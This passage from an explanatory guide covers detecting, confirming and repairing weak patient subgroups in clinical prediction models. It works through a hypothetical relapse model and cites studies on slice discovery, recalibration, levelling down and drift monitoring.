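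In 500 simulated datasets of 1,000 patients with a perfectly calibrated model, the tree made a false split 4.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. The table shows how often it detected real errors of different sizes. The error was largest in patients with two particular characteristics, and the first column gives the predicted risk for such a patient whose true risk is 30%.

| Predicted risk (true risk 30%) | Any split | Split on a correct feature | Found the combination |
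|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 11% | 6% | 1% |
| 35% | 36% | 25% | 2% |
| 41% | 94% | 92% | 29% |

With 1,000 patients, the tree reliably detects a large error but usually fails to identify which combination of characteristics causes it. Detection improved with more patients. The simulations covered only the calibration version, so the false-alarm rate for sensitivity is unknown.

Neher and Wolfson also tested the method on GUSTO-I, an early-1990s trial of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks, using the 30,510 patients who received one of two drugs. They fitted six models to predict death within 30 days on 20% of the patients, searched for weak slices in another 60% and kept the last 20% as a test set. The models ranged from a regression on age and Killip class, a four-level grade of heart failure, to a random forest with 17 predictors. All six had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.82.

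Despite these similar scores, the trees found groups with poor calibration in every model. Age, sex, blood pressure and Killip class came up repeatedly for all three measures that the researchers tried (calibration, sensitivity and positive predictive value). Most groups needed three or more conditions to describe. In one of the more detailed regression models, for example, the tree found:

- risk too low among 5,013 patients outside the United States with no earlier cardiovascular disease whose chest pain took more than an hour to ease;
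- risk too high among 5,993 patients in the United States with less severe heart failure and no damage to the front wall of the heart or certain other sites.

These are large groups, and a list of single features would have missed them. The simplest models tended to have the most extreme errors.

The groups' errors in the test set correlated strongly with their errors in the search, especially after the researchers dropped groups with fewer than 50 patients. This shows that the same groups had the largest errors both times, but the errors could still have been smaller in the test set.

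### Why a found slice looks worse than it is

As the earlier example of 40 equally good slices showed, the worst result in a long list is partly bad luck. The gap will usually shrink in new patients, because only the slice's real weakness will carry over.

The search also exaggerates the worst slice's weakness when the slices really do differ. Suppose it covers 100 separate slices with 30 relapses each, and the true sensitivities vary around 72.5% with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each slice's measured sensitivity has a standard error of about 8 points, which is more than the real variation. On average, the worst slice will show a sensitivity of about 49%, which is 24 points below the mean, but its true sensitivity will be about 66%, which is 6 or 7 points below.

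Correcting for multiple tests limits how many of the reported slices are false alarms, but it leaves each gap exaggerated. Trees exaggerate the gaps further because they also choose the cut point that makes the gap largest.

Before searching, the analyst sets some patients aside as a confirmation set. The analyst then searches the remaining patients, writes down the exact definition of each slice worth pursuing, and measures the model's performance on each of those slices once in the confirmation set. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the patients set aside had no influence on the choice of slices, so the estimates are unbiased and ordinary confidence intervals apply. There are also far fewer tests to correct for. With 13 slices carried forward, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0038, compared with 0.0000014 for all 34,716.

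Suppose the analyst of the relapse model randomly splits the 4,000 patients in half, and the search finds two slices that were not in the plan.

| Slice | Search half | Confirmation half |
|---|---|---|
| Treated before and living over 50 km away | 14 of 40 relapses caught: 35% (22 to 50) | 21 of 38 caught: 55% (40 to 70) |
| Taking steroids on the index date | 12 of 30 caught: 40% (25 to 58) | 14 of 32 caught: 44% (28 to 61) |

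In new patients, the sensitivity for distant patients rises to 55%, the same as for all previously treated patients, so distance makes no additional difference. Sensitivity remains low for patients on steroids. Even the top of the interval for this slice, 61%, is well below the model's overall sensitivity of 72.5%, so the next step is to look for a cause.

The main drawback of searching one half of the held-out set and confirming on the other is that each step has less data. Halving the set makes each confidence interval about 1.4 times as wide, and a slice with 20 relapses may have only ten left to confirm the weakness. An analyst with few outcomes may do better to search a short list of features, or to wait for new patients and use them as the confirmation set. Using later patients also shows whether the weakness lasts.

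Three rules keep the confirmation honest:

- Put all of a patient's admissions on the same side of the split, because one person's errors tend to repeat.
- Do not adjust a slice's definition after seeing its confirmation result.
- Do not go back for another search and reuse the same confirmation patients, because they have then helped to choose the next slices.

Confirmation at one hospital also says little about others. If a local laboratory's habits cause the weakness, it will show up in both halves.

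### Images and notes

All the methods above search recorded features. The feature that matters in an x-ray or a clinical note may not be recorded in the database, as with the chest drains that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues labelled by hand.

The usual alternative is clustering. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, describe four steps that most clustering methods share.

1. Convert each image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar lists. The numbers can come from the last layers of the model under test or from a separate network.
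2. Shorten the lists, keeping most of the information.
3. Run a clustering program that puts images with similar lists into the same group.
4. Rank the groups by the model's performance.

The same steps work for notes once a language model has turned each note into numbers. A person then has to look at the worst groups and work out what their members have in common.

Olesen and colleagues searched for weak slices in a model that detects atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, on chest x-rays. They clustered x-rays with and without the disease separately, so that differences in event rate could not affect the ranking. The best and worst groups seemed to differ in how often heart-monitor cables were visible, so the team labelled 100 x-rays from each group to check.

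| | Worst group: cables visible | Best group: cables visible |
|---|---|---|
| No atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| Atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

The pattern suggests that the model treats cables as a sign of disease. It gives false alarms on healthy lungs with cables and misses disease when there are no cables. The researchers were not radiologists and labelled only 400 images, but they used clustering to choose which ones.

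Clusters are best used as a source of ideas. Once someone names the feature that a cluster's images share, the analyst can label it in other images and measure it as an ordinary slice. Labeling it in patients who have not been diagnosed also makes the slice more practical, because a group found only among patients with the disease cannot guide care before diagnosis.

#### The 2026 chest x-ray study

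Bissoto and colleagues, whose results by sex and x-ray direction appeared earlier, also clustered images for the same model for enlarged hearts, using embeddings from a general-purpose image network combined with the model's predictions. They formed the groups on 22,263 validation images and measured the model on 22,281 test images, so the test images had no influence on the groups.

| | 15 discovered groups | Recorded groups |
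|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 0.10 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| AUROC | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| Share with an enlarged heart | 8% to 61% | 10% to 24% |

Bissoto and colleagues conclude that clustering exposes larger gaps than recorded features do. The ranges support this, but much of the difference comes from how the team formed the groups. The worst group's main characteristic was that the model had predicted an enlarged heart in nearly every image. Any such group would have a sensitivity near 1 and a specificity near 0, and this one had 0.98 and 0.02. Its accuracy would also be nearly the same as its positive predictive value. Based on the model's overall figures, a little under 60% of all its flags are correct, so an accuracy of 0.61 in this group is about what one would expect.

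Two other groups with low accuracy (0.76 and 0.77) also contained an unusual number of positive predictions. Without these three, accuracy in the discovered groups ranges from 0.83 to 0.92, a narrower range than in the recorded groups. An analyst who wants groups that reflect the patients should leave the model's predictions out of the clustering, or at least check how much the groups depend on them.

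Some of the other groups look more useful. In one made up largely of men with a high body mass index, the model caught only 10% of enlarged hearts. Another had many patients with pacemakers, which a doctor can see on the image. In a test, the researchers added two artificial marks to the x-rays, and the clusters separated all four combinations of them.

#### Groups without a name

Bissoto and colleagues described each group by comparing its recorded features with those of all other images. The dataset was unusually well annotated, but seven of the 15 descriptions still include the word "unknown". Two groups had similar descriptions, both mentioning tubes and other support devices, but sensitivity was 39% in one and 15% in the other, so they differ in some way that nobody recorded.

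The groups also depend on the network that produces the embeddings. When the researchers switched to a network trained on biomedical images, four groups were associated with lung diseases, up from none, and a group of older patients appeared.

Clinicians can do little with an unnamed group. They can send its members for specialist review, as Bissoto and colleagues suggest, but only if software assigns each new image to a group. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Metadata* that such groups may show clinicians that performance varies, but not what failed or why. Chung and colleagues had raised a similar objection for tabular data, where clusters mixed so many feature values that a person would have to read the cases to summarise them.

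Li and colleagues propose estimating the missing labels instead. Their method, CAPRA, trains programs to infer features such as age group, camera view or image quality from the image itself, and checks those estimates on a small set of images with known labels. This gives every slice a name from the start. Like a slice plan, however, the method can find only weaknesses related to the features on its list.

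Wrong labels also make gaps look smaller. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% on good images and 60% on poor ones, with equal numbers of each, and the program mislabels one image in five at random. The measured sensitivities would be 76% and 64%, so a 20-point gap would look like 12. CAPRA reduces this problem by giving each label a probability and giving less weight to uncertain labels. An analyst should still have a person label a sample of images from any slice that looks weak.

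## Finding the cause of a weak slice and what can repair it

The relapse model still appears weak on two slices after the checks so far: previously treated patients and patients taking steroids on the index date. The next step is to find out why, because a repair that works for one cause can be useless or harmful for another. For example, collecting more patients does not help a slice where the hospital records relapses incorrectly.

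| Cause | Check that reveals it | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Too few training patients | Retrain with growing numbers of slice patients and see whether accuracy is still rising | Collect more of them, or use a simpler model |
| A missing predictor | Add the slice condition as an input and see whether the predictions improve | Add the predictor that the condition stands for |
| A different link between predictors and outcome | Fit the model in the slice alone and compare the weight of each predictor | Let those weights vary, or build a separate model |
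| Wrong or late labels | Have clinicians re-read a sample of records | Correct the labels, or predict a better-recorded outcome |
| Missing measurements | Compare errors in patients with and without the measurement | Take the measurement first, or withhold the prediction |
| A harder group to predict | See whether more patients and more flexible models both fail to help | Find a new kind of measurement, or limit use |
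| Biased selection into the data | Compare the patients in the data with everyone the clinic treats | Bring in the missing patients |

A slice can be weak for several reasons at once. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, give a similar list and warn that none of the checks is guaranteed to work.

### Where prediction error comes from

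Petersen and colleagues divide a model's average squared error in a group into three parts:

expected squared error = squared bias + variance + irreducible error

- Bias: how far the model's predictions lie, on average over many possible training sets, from the best predictions that its inputs allow.
- Variance: how much the predictions would change with a different training set of the same size.
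- Irreducible error: what remains when every predicted risk is exactly right. A patient with a true risk of 30% either relapses or doesn't, which gives an average squared error of 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.21.

More training patients from a slice can lower its bias and variance but not its irreducible error, which falls only with better information about each patient. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), which divides error this way, proves that if irreducible error differs between two groups, no model can have equal error in both unless it gets more information or does worse than it could for at least one group.

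The number of training patients from a subgroup is a poor guide to why a model does worse on it. Petersen and colleagues discuss a chest x-ray study in which a network trained only on women still did worse on women than on men for some diseases, including pneumothorax. This may be because breast tissue partly hides the lungs on a frontal x-ray. In their own study of Alzheimer's disease and brain scans, increasing the share of women in a training set of fixed size slightly improved accuracy for both sexes.

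### Checking the labels

Labels are the first thing to check because every other check relies on them. Random label errors can make a good model look bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients relapse, and the model catches 80 of them and flags 10% of the other 900. If the records wrongly show a relapse for 45 of those 900 (5%), the model flags about 4.5 of the 45. Its measured sensitivity is then 84.5 ÷ 145, or 58%, although its real sensitivity is 80%.

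Systematic mistakes are worse because the model learns them. If doctors underdiagnose a disease in one group, the model learns to give that group lower risks, and a test set with the same mistakes will not reveal it. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained ten image models on labels that underdiagnosed one group and ten on clean labels, then tested all of them on clean data. The biased labels did no statistically significant harm when the images predicted group membership with an AUROC below 0.9, because the model then learned the correct pattern from the other group. The harm to the underdiagnosed group grew as group membership became easier to predict from the images. An analyst who suspects biased labels can therefore also test how well the model's inputs predict membership of the slice.

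Sometimes the hospital's records are accurate but the developers chose the wrong outcome. A well-known American program predicted healthcare costs to find patients who needed extra care. It predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients with the same score were sicker, because the health system had spent less on them. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, tested a method for spotting this problem early, which estimates from a small sample how many patients a model would need to learn each group's pattern. They used 1,024 patients, 3% of the data. Among high-risk patients, the estimates for Black and White patients differed by a factor of about 1.4 when the outcome was total cost, but the difference disappeared when the outcome was the number of active chronic conditions. The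 method can compare only recorded outcomes, so it doesn't replace clinicians' judgement.

### Running the other checks

To plot a learning curve, the analyst retrains the model with, say, a quarter, a half and all of the slice's training patients, keeps the rest of the training set the same, and measures accuracy in the slice each time. If the curve is still rising at the end, more patients from the slice will probably help.

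The analyst can also add the slice condition to the model as a yes-or-no input. If this improves predictions for new patients in the slice, then patients there have a different risk from other patients with the same inputs. Refitting the model in the slice alone helps to show why. If the predictors keep roughly the same weights and only the constant changes, the model probably lacks a factor that shifts risk for everyone in the slice. If the weights change, the link between predictors and outcome differs in the slice. A small slice gives noisy weights, so the comparison needs confidence intervals.

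Suppose these checks give the following results for the relapse model. Clinicians re-read 60 records of previously treated patients and agree with nearly all the relapse labels. The model's inputs are age, tumour stage and marker level, but not earlier treatment. Adding a "treated before" column brings the slice's O/E ratio close to 1 and barely changes the weights of the other inputs. The likely cause is a missing predictor. Training the original model on more previously treated patients would not fix it, because it cannot distinguish them from never-treated patients. The extra data would also raise the predicted risks for never-treated patients of the same age, stage and marker level.

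Automatic cause-finding can fail without warning. Using synthetic patients, Roy and colleagues built a check for whether a gap comes from wrong labels or from proxies, which are inputs that stand in for group membership. It moves the proxy columns towards the average of a reference group and measures how the gap changes. The check was right in all 144 controlled cases. When the researchers gave it the wrong proxy columns, it missed all 48 cases in which the model's use of proxies caused the gap, and its output gave no sign of a problem. If a check finds no missing predictor, the analyst can therefore rule out only the candidates they gave it.

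### Why the best possible model still performs unequally

Accuracy can also differ between groups when the model needs no repair. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) study an ideal model that gives every patient the exact probability of the outcome for that patient's inputs. They show that its accuracy will usually differ between groups, however much data the developers collect. Equal scores are therefore a poor test of whether a model serves every group well. They describe four simple ways in which groups can differ. Their framework, like van Amsterdam's, depends on whether the predictors cause the outcome or the disease causes the predictors.

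| Case | What differs between the groups | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of predictor values | The risk for any given values | One group is older, but age raises risk equally in both |
| Outcome shift | The risk for given values, because of something unrecorded | The mix of predictor values | Earlier treatment has left resistant cancer cells |
| Label shift | How common the disease is | How the disease looks in people who have it | A clinic that sees more of a disease with the same symptoms |
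| Presentation shift | How the disease looks | How common the disease is | A heart tracing that is normal in one group and a warning in another |

Real groups often combine these differences. If the ideal model has the patient's group as an input, it is calibrated in every group in all four cases, but its sensitivity and specificity generally differ between groups. Without that input, it is guaranteed to be calibrated in every group only under covariate shift. Its sensitivity and specificity must be equal across groups only under label shift, and only if it lacks that input.

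#### A comparison that adjusts for case mix

Pfohl and colleagues recommend a second comparison beside the ordinary one, to see how much of a gap comes from the mix of patients.

1. Choose what to adjust for: the predictors, the outcome or the model's score.
2. Estimate, from that variable alone, each patient's probability of belonging to the slice.
3. Weight everyone in the held-out set by that probability, so that the whole set has the same mix as the slice.
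4. Calculate the measure in the weighted set and subtract it from the slice's own figure.

A difference near zero means that the mix of patients explains the gap. The perfect model in the earlier example caught 43% of events in the mostly low-risk slice and 92% in the mostly high-risk one. The low-risk slice contained four in five of the patients at 10% risk and one in five of those at 30%. Weighting all 2,000 patients by these shares (0.8 and 0.2) gives 140 events, of which the model catches 60, or 43%. This is the same as in the slice, so nothing in the model needs repair.

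In the relapse example, the gap remains. A crude version adjusts only for whether the model flagged the patient. With the same proportion flagged as in the slice, the weighted set has a sensitivity of 66%, against 55% among previously treated patients. It has only 141 relapses per 800 patients, compared with 240 in the slice, because patients with the same flag relapse far more often if they have been treated before.

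A difference of zero does not show that the model fits well. Under covariate shift, when the analyst adjusts for all the predictors, a bad model that doesn't use group membership gives a difference of zero just as an ideal one does, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison is also uninformative when the inputs determine who is in the slice. If the slice is "aged 75 or over" and age is an input, the weights are 1 inside the slice and 0 outside it, so the difference is zero for any model. Adjusting for the predictors is most useful when the model doesn't use the fact that defines the slice, as with previously treated patients here.

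Their simulations, with 50,000 training and 20,000 test cases per setting, mostly matched the theory. They also tried the method on California census data. Differences in the predictors explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups in a model that predicted income, but not in one that predicted public health insurance. Neither task is medical, and nobody knows the true causes in those data.

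#### How selection bias defeats both comparisons

Both the ordinary and the adjusted comparison assume that the data represent the patients the clinic will treat. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each have a true relapse rate of 30%, and some patients are missing from the data because their follow-up is incomplete. The shares below come from a simulation by Pfohl and colleagues.

| | Group A | Group B |
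|---|---|---|
| Relapsed patients who stay in the data | 50% (150 of 300) | 25% (75 of 300) |
| Other patients who stay in the data | 80% (560 of 700) | 80% (560 of 700) |
| Relapse rate in the data | 21% | 12% |
| O/E ratio of an ideal model in the data | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| O/E ratio of the same model in the clinic | 1.42 | 2.54 |

On the selected data, the model looks perfectly calibrated in both groups, but it badly underestimates risk in the clinic, especially for group B. The analyst cannot detect this without outside information, such as a cancer registry or phone calls to a sample of the patients who dropped out. Selection that depends only on the model's inputs does less harm, because it doesn't change the risk for given inputs.

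### Recalibrating in the slice

Recalibration corrects the predicted risks and leaves the rest of the model alone. Analysts often change only the intercept, the constant that sets the overall level of risk. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a study of lung cancer models, did this separately for each hospital.

An even simpler method is to multiply each predicted risk in the slice by the slice's O/E ratio. This ratio is 1.5 for previously treated patients, so a patient whose original predicted risk was about 13.3% now reaches the clinic's 20% threshold.

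| Treated before (800 patients, 240 relapses) | Original model | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Relapses caught | 132 | 180 |
| Relapses missed | 108 | 60 |
| False alarms | 56 | 126 |
| Sensitivity | 55% | 75% |
| Specificity | 90% | 77.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 59% |

The clinic catches 48 more relapses and gets 70 more false alarms. That is about 1.5 false alarms for each extra relapse, fewer than the four its threshold implies it would accept. But a single factor cannot correct errors that vary with risk. The 82 patients with original predictions between 10% and 13.3% still go unflagged, and 22 of them (27%) relapse. Multiplying also pushes any original risk above 67% past 100%, so the analyst has to cap the results. Changing the intercept instead keeps every risk below 100% and raises low risks by a larger factor than high ones, so it would flag more of those 82 patients.

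Neither method improves the ranking within the slice, so recalibration does little for a slice in which the model cannot tell patients apart.

Recalibrating one slice can worsen the calibration of another that overlaps with it. Multicalibration adjusts the predictions repeatedly until every listed group is calibrated, within a set margin, at each level of risk. Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, used it on models that predict whether an emergency patient will need a hospital bed, with data from 160,016 visits to one Boston hospital and 22,222 to another. The average calibration error across groups defined by race, ethnicity and gender together fell from 0.083 to 0.065 at the first hospital and from 0.111 to 0.080 at the second, while the overall AUROC changed by no more than 0.01. Correcting for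 one characteristic at a time reduced this error less.

The outcome in that study was a doctor's decision to admit. At the first hospital, 14% of Black patients' visits and 39% of White patients' visits ended in admission. Differences in age and illness may explain much of this gap. But if doctors were too slow to admit some Black patients, a model calibrated to their decisions would repeat the mistake.

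### The case against recalibrating by reflex

In *Against reflexive recalibration*, an editorial in *Diagnostic and Prognostic Research*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) object to adjusting a miscalibrated model without first asking why it is miscalibrated. Among other works, they criticise the 2019 paper on calibration by Van Calster and colleagues for its advice to consider updating a model when its predictions are poor in a new setting.

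Their main example is a model of cancer recurrence that works at hospital A and is miscalibrated at hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists examine tumours differently. The right response depends on facts outside the dataset:

- If hospital B's pathology is unusual, most other hospitals should keep the original model.
- If hospital A's is unusual, most should use the recalibrated one.
- If both approaches are common, each hospital should choose the version that matches its own.
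- If there is also a third common approach, somebody has to build a third version.
- If hospital B is about to adopt hospital A's approach, even hospital B should keep the original.

Suppose a slice of patients followed up at a partner hospital has an O/E ratio of 0.70 because 30% of their relapses never reach the records. Recalibration would cut their predicted risks by 30%. The slice's O/E ratio would then be 1.0, but some patients who need closer follow-up would no longer get it.

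The editorial also lists studies in which researchers did look for the cause. One prostate cancer model came from a screening trial that asked every man about his family history. Ordinary clinics tend to record only notable cases, such as an aggressive cancer in a close relative, so a recorded family history implies a higher risk in their patients. In another study, two dementia models remained miscalibrated after researchers changed the intercept, because the effects of predictors such as body mass index and cholesterol varied with age.

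Some teams still use a fixed threshold to decide which groups to recalibrate. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a 2026 study of deaths in intensive care, marked any group with a calibration gap above 0.02 for recalibration before release. One was a group of 895 Black patients with a gap of 0.024. If about one in ten of them died, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.01. The researchers also checked many groups without correcting for multiple comparisons, so the rule could easily lead to recalibration for a gap that was partly due to chance.

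Swaminathan and colleagues do not oppose recalibration itself, and they accept that a hospital may lack the data or time for a full investigation. While an investigation continues, the relapse model also keeps missing 45% of relapses among previously treated patients. A reasonable compromise is to rule out wrong labels and biased selection first, because recalibration makes those two problems worse. The clinic can then recalibrate as a temporary measure while the analyst looks for the missing predictor.

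### Changing the threshold

Lowering the threshold for previously treated patients from 20% to 13.3% flags the same people as multiplying their predicted risks by 1.5. But with the lower threshold, the screen still shows 14% for a patient whose risk is above 20%, and the doctor may pass that figure on. A separate threshold is adequate when staff see only the alert, and it may be the only option for a hospital that cannot alter a commercial model.

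Roy and colleagues compared the two kinds of repair in 48 test runs on synthetic data, measuring the largest gap in error rates between groups before and after each repair. Choosing a threshold for each group to equalize error rates narrowed the gap in all 48 runs, by 0.285 on average. Fitting the calibration equation (an intercept and a slope) for each group improved calibration, as intended, but narrowed the gap in only 19 runs.

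Equal sensitivity across slices is often the wrong target. In the perfect-model example, giving both slices the same sensitivity requires acting on some patients at 10% risk or ignoring some at 30%. When the risks are already correct, using a separate threshold for a slice means the clinic trades missed cases against false alarms differently for different patients, and it needs a medical reason to do so.

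### Adding a predictor

The natural repair for the relapse model is to add treatment history. A "treated before" column would correct the average predicted risk in the slice. The number of earlier treatments or the time since the last one might also improve the ranking within the slice, which recalibration cannot do.

A column added to the model to repair a weak slice should describe the cause of the weakness where possible. Swaminathan and colleagues point out that changing the intercept for a racial group is the same as adding race to the model, and that many doctors object to this unless there is a strong causal reason. If the real cause is late diagnosis, a column for tumour stage at diagnosis would help patients of every race who were diagnosed late.

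Some weak slices need a better measurement of a predictor that the model already has. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) proves that, in linear regression, noise in the inputs can create gaps between groups that neither more data nor a separate model will close. One of its suggestions is to repeat the measurement to estimate the noise and correct for it. For a blood marker, this could mean averaging two samples.

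### Collecting more patients from the slice

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested this repair on the weakest slice that AFISP found in their deterioration model, the 562 admissions with anaemia and nonspecific lung disease, where the AUROC was 0.81. They kept the other training patients fixed, added increasing numbers of patients from the slice, retrained the model and averaged the results of ten random draws at each size. The AUROC in the slice rose steadily. At 2,000 training patients it was comparable to that of many of the other weak slices, though still below the overall 0.986. The AUROC for all patients also rose.

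The experiment doesn't show whether the cause was too few training patients with lung disease or the lack of training patients from four of the test hospitals. Retraining changed both at once, because the extra patients with lung disease came from those four hospitals. Adding the same number of patients without lung disease from those hospitals would have separated the two effects.

The repair also needs a lot of data. The test set was a random fifth of the admissions, so the five hospitals' training sets together held only about 2,250 admissions of this kind over six years. A single hospital would take decades to collect 2,000.

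Gulamali and colleagues use their sample-size estimates to decide whom to recruit. If data from each group also improves the model's predictions for the other, recruiting equal numbers from both is enough. If one group is more varied and harder to learn, the extra patients should all come from that group. In their chest x-ray data, this narrowed the AUROC gap between groups by between 29% and 96.5%, depending on the finding.

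### Building a separate model

A separate model for a slice can learn patterns specific to that slice, but it trains on fewer patients, so its variance is higher. Markus tested this trade-off on Dutch primary care records in *Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models*. The two tasks were predicting hospital readmission within 30 days (44,938 patients, 11.0% readmitted) and dementia within five years (30,985 patients, 2.3% with dementia). For each task, she compared a single model for all patients with separate models for men and women, using two kinds of algorithm.

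Training separate models for men and women did not help. Within each sex, their AUROC differed from the shared model's by between −0.022 and +0.004, with the largest falls for dementia in men. The gaps between men and women in true and false positive rates also widened, especially for dementia. A shortage of cases is a plausible reason, because the dementia model for men was trained on only about 270 men with dementia. The shared model could also use sex as a predictor, so it could already account for some of the differences between men and women.

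These results come from one database and one way of dividing patients. Men and women probably share most of the links between risk factors and these outcomes. Children and adults might not, so separate models for them could be worthwhile even though each would have less data to train on. A compromise is to use one model but give a few predictors different weights in the slice.

### Limiting use

Sometimes a slice is weak because its patients' outcomes are harder to predict. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports on a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The Epic model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be hard to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients, and that such models may be most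 useful at hospitals with less sick patients. If they are right, recalibration would not help much at hospitals with sicker patients.

The clinic can withhold the prediction for a slice, show it with a warning, or send those patients to a specialist. Before withholding it, the analyst should find out what would replace it. The original relapse model catches 55% of relapses among previously treated patients. If doctors would catch only 40% without the model, switching it off for them would harm the patients the restriction was meant to protect.

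### Levelling down

A clinic can also close a gap by making the model worse for the patients it works well for, which is called levelling down. In the relapse example, raising the threshold for never-treated patients until the model caught only 55% of their relapses would make sensitivity equal in the two groups. The model would then miss 140 more relapses, and previously treated patients would be no better off.

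An automatic method set to equalise error rates can level down without anyone noticing, most likely when one group is harder to predict. Petersen and colleagues consider levelling down especially questionable in medicine and argue for improving performance in the weaker group with more and better data. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) takes the same position, on the grounds that doctors have a duty to do what is best for patients and to avoid harming them.

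*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes combining equality with a baseline for each group, so that a repair cannot make any group worse off than it was. In one of their methods, Lett and colleagues minimised the highest rate of missed admissions in any group, together with overall error, instead of requiring equal rates. The average rate of missed admissions across groups fell from 14.2% to 12.5% at one hospital and from 10.8% to 10.2% at the other, though precision dropped at very high thresholds at the second hospital.

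Small losses for other groups can be harder to judge. *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models* describes a survival model retrained to put more weight on whichever racial group it served worst. The time-averaged Brier score for Black patients improved from 0.367 to 0.197, while the scores for White and Asian patients got slightly worse. Most people would accept that exchange, but no version of the model was accurate enough to guide care. The average gap between predicted and observed survival probabilities was above 0.4 for the whole cohort both before and after retraining.

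The simplest safeguard is to report every repair with its effect on the slice, on the complement and on all patients.

### Re-testing a repair on fresh patients

The analyst estimated the factor of 1.5 from the same 800 patients in whom the recalibrated model then caught 180 relapses, so those results are likely to be a little too good. The same is likely when the analyst tests a new threshold, predictor or model on the patients used to fit it, even if those patients came from the confirmation set.

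Patients who finish treatment after the test period ends are the obvious choice for a fresh test of the relapse model. The analyst freezes the repaired model, runs both versions on these patients without showing clinicians the predictions, and compares the predictions with the outcomes a year later. If 100 previously treated patients in this new group relapse and the repaired model catches 75, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is 66% to 82%, clearly above the old 55%. At a relapse rate of 30%, observing 100 relapses takes about 330 previously treated patients.

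The re-test should cover three other things:

- The complement, in case the repair has changed its predictions. Recalibrating one slice leaves everyone else's risks alone, while retraining the model can change all of them.
- Slices that overlap with the repaired one, such as patients aged 75 or over.
- The workload, since the repaired model flags 306 of the 800 previously treated patients where the original flagged 188.

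### Watching the slice after release

A repair can stop working when patients, equipment or medical practice change. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) presents the view of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines and devices regulator. The group distinguishes changes in the patients or their measurements, changes in how common or how well recorded the outcome is, and changes in how the patient data relate to the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, a routine software update to a mammography machine slightly altered its images, and the unchanged AI that read them recalled three times as many women for further tests. Slicing by scanner and software version would have located the problem quickly.

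Relapse takes a year to confirm, so the clinic needs earlier signs of a problem. Each month it can compare the slice's size, predictor values, share of missing measurements and average predicted risk with the figures from the test period. The analyst can then investigate any shift, though a shift does not prove that accuracy has fallen. When outcomes arrive, the clinic should track the slice's O/E ratio and sensitivity separately from the overall figures.

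Monthly figures for one slice are noisy. A common method, CUSUM (cumulative sum), adds up small deviations until they amount to something:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this month's deviation − allowance)

The deviation is the gap between observed and expected, in standard errors. Suppose the allowance is 0.5, the alarm threshold is 4, and the deviations over six months are 1.0, 0.8, 1.5, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6. No single month's deviation is statistically significant. But each month adds its deviation minus the allowance to a running total, which goes from 0.5 to 0.8, 1.8, 2.5, 3.4 and then 4.5, triggering the alarm in the sixth month.

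Roy and colleagues used CUSUM to follow gaps between groups in synthetic patients. False alarms and missed changes depended much more on the simulated cohort than on the disease. An alarm threshold tuned on one hospital's patients may therefore work badly at another, so each hospital should set its own from a period when the model was known to be working.

An alarm should lead to the same search for causes as the original weak slice. Closer follow-up can change the O/E ratio even when the model is as good as before, for instance by finding relapses earlier. Subbaswamy and colleagues also suggest repeating the search for unlisted slices as data build up after release, because some groups will be new and others will only then be large enough to measure.

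## Deciding which weak slices matter clinically

A gap in accuracy harms patients when it changes their care in a way that affects their outcomes. Some models' predictions don't lead to a change in care. *Incremental Prognostic Value of Albumin-Anchored Inflammatory Ratios Beyond a SOFA-Based Model* (2026) describes models that predict death in an intensive care unit where two thirds of the patients died, and concedes that no clinical action follows automatically from such a prediction. A weak slice in those models might interest researchers, but it would not change anyone's care. The relapse model, by contrast, triggers closer follow-up, so the analyst can trace its errors to patients who missed follow-up they needed or received follow-up they didn't need.

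### Questions for each weak slice

The order of the five questions below saves work, because a clear answer to an early one can settle the matter.

#### Does the error cross the decision threshold?

As the calibration figures showed, the relapse model underestimates risk for previously treated patients at every level, but the clinic acts only at 20%.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Average prediction | Actual relapse rate | Would the right figure change the decision? |
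|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 412 | 5% | 9% | No |
| 10% to under 20% | 200 | 15% | 35% | Yes |
| 20% or more | 188 | 59% | 70% | No |

Patients in the top row relapse nearly twice as often as the model predicts, but their average risk is still well below the threshold. Those in the bottom row already get closer follow-up. The clinically important error is in the middle row, where 200 patients with an average risk of 35% don't get closer follow-up. Because these are averages, some patients in the top row may also have a true risk above 20%, but the clinic can't use the model to identify them.

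#### What happens to a patient whom the model misses or falsely flags?

A missed relapse does less harm if something else catches it soon. That happened less often for previously treated patients, as 65% of their missed relapses were discovered only through symptoms, compared with 27% for other patients.

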